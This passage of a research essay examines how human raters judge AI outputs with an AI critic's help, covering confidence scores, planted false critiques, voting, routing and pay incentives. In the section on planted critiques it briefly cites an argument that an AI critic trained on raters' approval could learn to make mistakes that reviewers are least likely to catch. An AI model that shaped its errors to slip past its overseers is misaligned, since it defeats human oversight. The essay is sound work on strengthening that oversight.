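A confidence score could help raters distinguish right claims from wrong ones if it is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). According to Wang and colleagues, showing the score brought people's trust closer to the level the model warranted.

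Better-calibrated trust in the critic makes labels more accurate only if raters are right when the critic is unsure. If both find the same outputs hard, a rater who responds to a low confidence score by relying on their own judgment will do no better than the critic.

Jain and colleagues' experiment is a harder test, because its raters were better than the assistant on the sentences where its confidence was low. The assistant's scores were fairly well calibrated, and the researchers told raters they could read the percentage as the likelihood that its rating was correct. Its confidence on these sentences was 62% or lower, which the display would have labelled "low", so raters had good reason to trust their own judgment. They still over-relied on verdicts shown with a score.

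The score itself may not have caused this, because bare verdicts also seemed to do some harm. But the low scores clearly didn't protect raters, possibly because a score of 60% is only useful to someone who knows their own accuracy on similar sentences. A developer could show the rater's record next to the critic's, for example "On claims like this, you have been right 67% of the time and the critic 60%". This would need a set of past ratings with known answers.

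Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that uncertainty may work better expressed in words than in numbers. A critic could write "I'm not sure this is a bug, because I haven't checked how `range` treats its end point", which also tells the rater what to check. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models don't yet express their uncertainty reliably, and that their fluent, confident style can pass for expertise. A developer should therefore check stated confidence against real outcomes before showing it to raters.

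Asking raters how much they trust the critic doesn't seem to be a substitute for telling them how often it is wrong. In an *Adjust for Trust* (2025) experiment, people who had to report their trust in the AI over-relied on it 34.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for people who didn't. Accuracy was 61.9% for those who reported their trust and 60.2% for those who didn't.

### Staying silent when unsure

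A critic can withhold weak claims instead of showing them with a low confidence score. This raises its precision, and the developer can tell raters that it comments only when it has something worthwhile to add.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an answer before seeing any advice from the AI. About half had an AI that advised every time. The others learned that their AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and it gave none on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

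| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially skilled (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The selective adviser was more persuasive to self-rated experts and less persuasive to everyone else. The difference between the two groups' responses was significant, though the drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the experts also reported less mental effort with the selective adviser, which may be why they were more willing to listen to it. Raters with relevant expertise might likewise take a critic more seriously if it left out minor complaints.

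The experiment can't show whether this improves judgment, because the advice was always sound and the AI withheld it at random. The self-rated experts followed the selective adviser more often, even though it was no more accurate. If a critic's silence makes the claims it does make more persuasive, the false ones among them will be more persuasive too. The developer would have to measure whether the gain in precision makes up for that.

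When the critic makes no comment, the interface also needs to show whether it found nothing or withheld a possible problem. The program is probably sound in the first case but deserves a closer look in the second. In the experiment, participants saw the message "No advice available". A rater could easily take an empty comment box as approval.

### Learning the critic's record by using it

Raters also judge the critic from experience, but that experience can mislead them if they get no feedback. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* cites research in which non-expert annotators often accepted incorrect labels as valid and so overestimated the system's accuracy. A rater who believes the false range claim and counts it as one more bug the critic caught would overestimate the critic in the same way.

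General experience with AI doesn't seem to help much. In the *Adjust for Trust* data, over-reliance was between 26.9% and 29.9% whether people used AI weekly or less often. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, the AI's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on people's later performance, though early mistakes can only warn people who notice them.

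Feedback after each item would solve this, but the developer has to know the correct verdict. In practice, that limits feedback to the minority of outputs whose verdicts experts or thorough tests have already settled. Suppose a rater takes three minutes per program, and one program in ten has a known verdict and is followed by 30 seconds of feedback. A hundred programs then take 305 minutes and produce 90 new labels, or 17.7 an hour instead of 20 without feedback. Feedback would have to raise accuracy from 83.2% to 94% to keep the number of correct labels per rater-hour the same.

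Training raters in advance takes less time because they do it only once. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment took a median of 18 minutes to complete a tutorial that included practice with the model and strategies for questioning it. For a rater who then works 40 hours, that is less than 1% of the time. But these participants still did slightly worse than the model alone, so general advice on questioning an AI isn't enough.

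Training raters on the critic's typical mistakes is more specific than telling them how often it is wrong. A rater might go through ten of its past false claims and see how to expose each one. Jain and colleagues cite research finding that people and AI complement each other better when the people have learned their own strengths and weaknesses and the AI's. Recchia and colleagues mention work by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, who tried teaching people plain-language rules for when to rely on a model.

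The training has to explain why the mistakes happen. The participants in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* found its tutorial useful, but couldn't understand why certain features marked a text as deceptive or genuine. A rater who learns only that off-by-one claims are usually false may start rejecting them unread, including the 25% that are real. It would be better to teach the rater that the critic often gets wrong how `range` treats its end point, and that running the function with a small n shows whether the claim is true.

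### Planting wrong critiques

A developer can also insert critiques that it knows to be false and see whether raters accept them. The procedure might work like this:

1. The developer collects outputs with known verdicts and false critiques of the sound ones, preferably real mistakes the critic has made.
2. The rating software mixes these into the rater's ordinary work, along with valid critiques of outputs known to be flawed.
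3. The rater judges them as usual, having agreed in advance to work that includes such tests.
4. The software then reveals the planted critique and explains what was wrong with it.
5. The developer records the result and keeps the planted items out of the training data.

Step 2 includes valid critiques because a rater who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Together, the two sets of critiques measure both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same rater. Step 4 also provides feedback, and the chance of a planted critique gives raters a reason to keep checking a critic that is nearly always right.

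No published experiment appears to test whether planted critiques keep raters vigilant. Beck and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that they do, though it concerns only the AI's first three suggestions, not errors planted throughout the work.

The method measures acceptance rates more precisely for groups than for individuals. Suppose raters see one planted critique an hour. After 20 hours, a rater who has accepted 6 of the 20 could have a true acceptance rate from about 15% to 52%. Fifty such raters give 1,000 results, which narrows the range for the group to about 27–33% if their responses are independent. If raters review 20 programs an hour, the planted critiques alone take up 5% of their time.

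Planted critiques also make the critic look worse than it is. The better critic described earlier makes 196 flags per 1,000 outputs, of which 16 are false. If the developer plants 50 more false ones, 66 of 246 flags are false, and the precision raters see drops from 92% to 73%. They may then become too sceptical of the critic's real claims. The distortion is greatest for very accurate critics, which raters are also most likely to stop checking. Revealing each planted critique straight away helps raters separate it from the critic's own mistakes, and a developer can plant fewer as the critic improves.

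The planted mistakes should also be as hard to spot as the real ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers train AI agents to do safety research, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. A critic trained on raters' approval could develop the same problem. Raters might then miss most of the critic's own mistakes even if they caught every planted one.

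### When the record goes out of date

A critic's precision depends on the share of outputs that are flawed, so it can change even if the critic stays the same. A critic that flags 90% of flawed outputs and 30% of sound ones has a precision of 43% when 20% of outputs are flawed. If the developer's model improves and only 5% are flawed, the critic's precision falls to 14%, because there are fewer real flaws to find and more sound outputs to flag by mistake. On a harder task where half the outputs are flawed, it rises to 75%. A rater who assumed 43% precision on every task would trust the critic far too much when 5% of outputs are flawed and too little when half are.

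Updating the critic can make every error rate given to raters obsolete. Raters who have learned to dismiss off-by-one claims may keep dismissing them after a new version gets them right. Raters' own skill also changes, and Jain and colleagues' practised raters did better without help than less practised ones, so raters who were right to defer to the critic at first might not be right to later.

Keeping the record current takes a lot of expert time. To estimate a precision of around 43% to within 10 points, a developer has to verify about 95 flags. If each takes the fifty minutes that McAleese and colleagues' reviewers typically spent on an example, that is about 79 hours of work. Separate figures for four types of claim would take four times as long, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each major update. The developer also has to verify the flags independently of the raters'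 ordinary judgments, because a record based only on the errors raters caught would leave out all the false claims they believed.

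## Getting the most from limited rater time

Every safeguard described so far uses time that raters could spend on more ratings. With 100 rater-hours and three minutes per rating, raters can judge 2,000 outputs once each, or about 670 outputs three times each. If a protocol adds a minute to every rating, they can judge 1,500 outputs once each. A protocol that protects raters from a mistaken critic therefore has to improve the evaluation more than other uses of the same hours would, including collecting ratings from people who never see the critic.

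### Majority voting

The simplest way to use extra rater hours is to have several raters judge the same output separately and take the majority verdict. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4% of the time.

Real raters gain less from voting than independent raters would, because they tend to find the same outputs hard. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, voting with about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, accuracy would have been about 90%. The paper's appendix gives the voted figure as 84.7%, which is still well short of 90%. Single ratings produced about 19 correct labels per rater-hour, while voted ratings produced fewer than 4.

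A developer can save rater time in a three-rater vote by asking for the third rating only when the first two disagree, since otherwise it can't change the verdict. Raters with 75% accuracy disagree 37.5% of the time, so this cuts the average from 3 ratings per output to about 2.4.

### Giving the AI one of the votes

An AI can take the place of one of the three raters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure of this kind, called the hybrid confirmation tree:

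1. A person and an AI judge the same case, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment settles it.

Nobody reads the AI's answer before judging, so nobody can anchor on it. When there are only two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then:

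accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where both people are right, and the second covers cases where one person and the AI are right.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, they paired up people who had judged without AI, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared this with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data.

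The first person and the AI disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the tree used 1.20 to 1.49 human judgments per case. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra judgments depends on what the labels are for. If people with AI advice were right 80% of the time, a gain of 4.45 points would mean about 6% more correct labels for at least 20% more judgments. Correct labels per rater-hour would fall unless people judge much faster when they have no advice to read.

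The tree was more accurate overall than people with advice because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so on these figures it would lose its advantage if the AI were wrong more than about 47% of the time (10.4 / 22.3). People with advice mostly stuck to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, because people and AI often make the same mistakes.

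So the tree mainly corrects under-reliance. The result could be different for a developer whose raters already follow the critic too readily, because the comparison group would then be people who accept most advice.

The tree also has to be more accurate than accepting all of the AI's answers. According to the formula, this happens only when the AI's accuracy is below h² / (h² + (1 − h)²), which is about 84% if raters are right 70% of the time and 94% if they are right 80% of the time. Above that limit, two raters who both disagree with the AI are more likely to be wrong than the AI is.

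Good raters are most useful as the second judge. In five datasets that recorded how well each person did with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers. When a low performer's disagreements with the AI went to a high performer, the result was 17 points better than when the low performer got AI advice. When they went to another low performer, it was 1 point worse. A developer with a few expert raters could therefore reserve them for disagreements. Sending disagreements to a second judge works poorly when nobody can judge the case unaided. On fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time, it did worse than showing people the AI's verdict along with its stated accuracy.

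### Using the tree with a critic

The tree needs a verdict from the AI, but many critics write only comments. A developer can derive a verdict by counting an output as flawed if the critic reports a serious flaw and as sound otherwise. The developer has to decide what counts as serious. If every complaint about documentation counted, nearly every output that the first rater passed would go to a second rater.

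The critic from the previous section, which flags 90% of flawed outputs and 30% of sound ones, shows what this could achieve. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, raters correctly judge 80% of flawed outputs and 80% of sound ones, and all mistakes are independent.

| Procedure | Ratings per output | Accuracy | Correct labels per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the critic's flags | 0 | 74% | – |
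| One rater | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| One rater and the critic, with a second rater if they disagree | 1.36 | 87.7% | 0.65 |
| Two raters, with a third if they disagree | 2.32 | 89.6% | 0.39 |

The critic is less accurate than any rater, but giving it a vote provides most of the benefit of a three-person vote with a little over half the ratings. Gains would be smaller in practice because the critic and the raters would make some of the same mistakes.

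For the summing function, this procedure works well against the false claim about the range. The first rater passes the function, the critic's claim counts as a vote against it, and a second rater who hasn't read the claim passes it too. The procedure works badly when the critic is right about something raters tend to miss. If the critic correctly points out that the function doesn't raise an error for negative numbers, two raters who both overlook this will outvote the critic without anyone having read its comment.

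The developer can fix this by showing the second rater the critique after that rater records a verdict. Raters then read critiques only for the 36% of outputs in dispute, which limits the renewed risk of anchoring to those outputs. The developer should also treat "flawed" verdicts as matching only if they name the same flaw. Otherwise, a rater who fails the function for missing documentation would seem to confirm the critic's false claim about the range.

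### Sending people only the doubtful items

In the tree, a person looks at every case. Routing saves more time by accepting the AI's answer when it is confident and sending only the rest to people. The gain over using the AI alone is:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. They sent people the 280 sentences (14.6%) on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the model, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8) to 89.3%.

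When raters saw quotations from web pages, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But some of these raters had done the task before. In a later wave of practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice probably explains part of the two-point gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may inflate the results slightly, although other thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone.

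Xu and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters on those items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI with routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |

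Routing items to people when the AI is unsure works if the AI's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong and people are better than the AI on those items. Both conditions held in Jain and colleagues' study. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. When it was unsure, raters were usually stuck too.

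People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The test was also too small to detect a 0.4-point gain reliably. On questions that people could answer by searching the web, the nearest match to Jain and colleagues' task, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is about the same gain as in their study, but on 180 questions it is three more right answers.

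A critic's developer can check both conditions on a sample of outputs with known verdicts before adopting routing. If the critic's confidence is uninformative, routing by task type may work better. Xu and colleagues noticed that in one deception dataset, people recognised social manipulation while the model recognised technical threats. A developer could send all off-by-one claims to raters if the critic is often wrong about them, however confident it sounds.

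Once the right items go to raters, the first rating of each item improves accuracy far more than later ones. In Jain and colleagues' last wave, one unaided rating for each of the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.7%, or about one more correct label for every 7 ratings. Taking a vote of about 3.6 ratings per sentence raised it further, to 90.3%, or one more correct label for about every 60 extra ratings.

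With routing, nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues' model got about 236 sentences wrong, and it was confident in about 125 of those answers. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. A developer can have raters judge a random sample of the confident items, which will correct few errors but will show how common confident mistakes are and whether they follow a pattern.

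### Making the right answer as easy as the wrong one

The rating form also affects how much effort raters spend on each item. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to enter a correction for each figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than people who could reject with one click. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). There was no difference in accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

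The extra work thus made people reluctant to object, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. If a rater can accept a critic's claim with one click but has to write a sentence to delete it, false claims will survive. The developer can remove this bias by requiring a sentence either way, though that adds time to every claim.

The most accurate 10% of participants in that experiment earned a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. People may already have been trying their best, or may have thought they had little chance of winning. Many errors were also hard to spot, however hard people tried. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

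### Paying people to think for themselves

Deferring to an AI can be a sensible way to earn money. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a worker who earns a reward for each correct answer, may lose money for a wrong one, and bears some cost in effort when working out the answer alone. The worker earns most by accepting the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ worker's chance − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

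If a correct answer pays 6p, a wrong one carries no penalty, and avoiding the effort is worth 1p to the worker, then avoiding it is worth as much as about 17 percentage points of accuracy (1/6). A worker who would be right 80% of the time alone therefore does best to accept an AI's answer even if the AI is right just over 63% of the time. This over-reliance involves no bias, and better information about the AI would not prevent it.

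Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for answers that people work out themselves. They tested it with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, then accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. The second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen it themselves. The third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

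| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct labels per rater-hour | 196 | 204 | 185 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But when everyone could earn a bonus on every photograph, many people collected it by choosing "solve" and then entering the AI's answer, which they had just seen. The targeted bonus raised accuracy where people's judgment was most useful, but it slowed them, so they produced about 5% fewer correct labels per hour.

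The paper reports highly significant overall differences in accuracy, but they are tiny (an effect size of about 0.09). Between two groups of 60 people, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance, so the significance probably comes from how the researchers weighted the data. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer is much larger and more trustworthy.

This bonus may have changed behaviour when Beck and colleagues' bonus did not because it rewarded a particular action on each item rather than a high final rank. A developer could pay raters more for correct verdicts on outputs where the critic is unsure, and use outputs with known verdicts to decide who has earned the extra pay. A bonus for merely disagreeing with the critic would encourage raters to reject good claims. An accuracy bonus can also help raters who have no assistant. In Jain and colleagues'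 study, a bonus raised these raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant would have gotten wrong.

### Letting raters say that they don't know

A rater who can't judge an output can save time by saying so, so the developer can send it to someone else. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

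In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. People with AI were right on 10% of questions and had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, while people without it were right on 28% and had an average confidence of 30. The AI had the same effect on declining when its answer appeared automatically, as a critique usually does.

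The researchers then paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, so guessing paid off only if the guess was more likely right than wrong. People with AI asked for its advice a little less often and got more answers right (17% compared with 10% in one experiment). But they still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of questions, while people without AI who faced the same stakes declined 21% to 41%.

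These experiments show the worst case, because the AI was almost always wrong. If a critic is usually right, raters may often do well to follow it instead of saying "I don't know". The results still suggest that raters will rarely use a "can't tell" button if they see the critique first. A developer could offer the button in the first judgment, before the critique appears, and send the outputs marked "can't tell" to another rater. The developer also has to avoid penalising its use. Jain and colleagues told raters to try to avoid "Can't confidently assess" and counted it as a wrong answer.

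### What time pressure does

Quotas are the most direct way to get more ratings per hour, but they can strengthen anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they judged half the images under a time limit.

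The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct earlier estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Hurried experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

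Some of this extra reliance was reasonable, because the AI's help offset the accuracy the experts lost under time pressure. But it is dangerous on items the AI gets wrong. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, so a quota may do the most damage with new raters. Time pressure had a similar effect in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

### Measured time per judgment

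The table lists measured times for the designs in this and earlier sections. A dash marks rows where the figures don't convert into correct verdicts.

| Design | Time per judgment | Accuracy | Correct labels per rater-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no help, all sentences | 2.4 min | 75.1% | 19 |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations, accuracy on the 280 hard sentences | 4.1 min | 75.1% | 11 |
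| Kim and colleagues, AI answer alone | 0.97 min | 44.5% | 27 |
| Kim and colleagues, AI answer with links | 1.32 min | 52.6% | 24 |
| Si and colleagues, one AI explanation | 1.0 min | 74% | 44 |
| Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages | 2.5 min | 73% | 18 |
| Parrish and colleagues, opposing arguments and rebuttals | 2.2 min | 72.2% | 20 |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | 7 min | 73% | 6 |
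| Recchia and colleagues, AI answer, then online research | 20 min | 74% | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, no help | 3 min | 28% (hard questions) to 44% (all) | 6 to 9 |
| Beck and colleagues, checking an AI's figure | 48 sec | 67% | 50 |
| Holstein and colleagues, ordinary pay | 12 sec | 64.3% | 196 |
| Holstein and colleagues, targeted bonus | 13 sec | 65.3% | 185 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, judging first or advice first | 139 to 152 sec per X-ray | 90% to 91% of findings | – |
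| McAleese and colleagues, writing a code review | 50 min | – | – |
| Berger and colleagues, hybrid confirmation tree | 1.20 to 1.49 judgments per case | – | – |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, and even those aren't always. Checking one figure in a table takes much less time than researching a point of contract law, whatever protocol the raters follow. When a study timed two designs on the same items, the design that gave raters more to check usually produced fewer correct labels per hour.

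Jain and colleagues' two rows are the easiest to misread. The waves used different sentences and conditions, so the drop from 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave to between 13.0 and 14.8 in later ones does not measure how much assistance slows raters. The 13.0, for example, averages four groups, three of which had assistance. To find how much a protocol slows raters, a developer has to time them with and without it on the same outputs during the same period.
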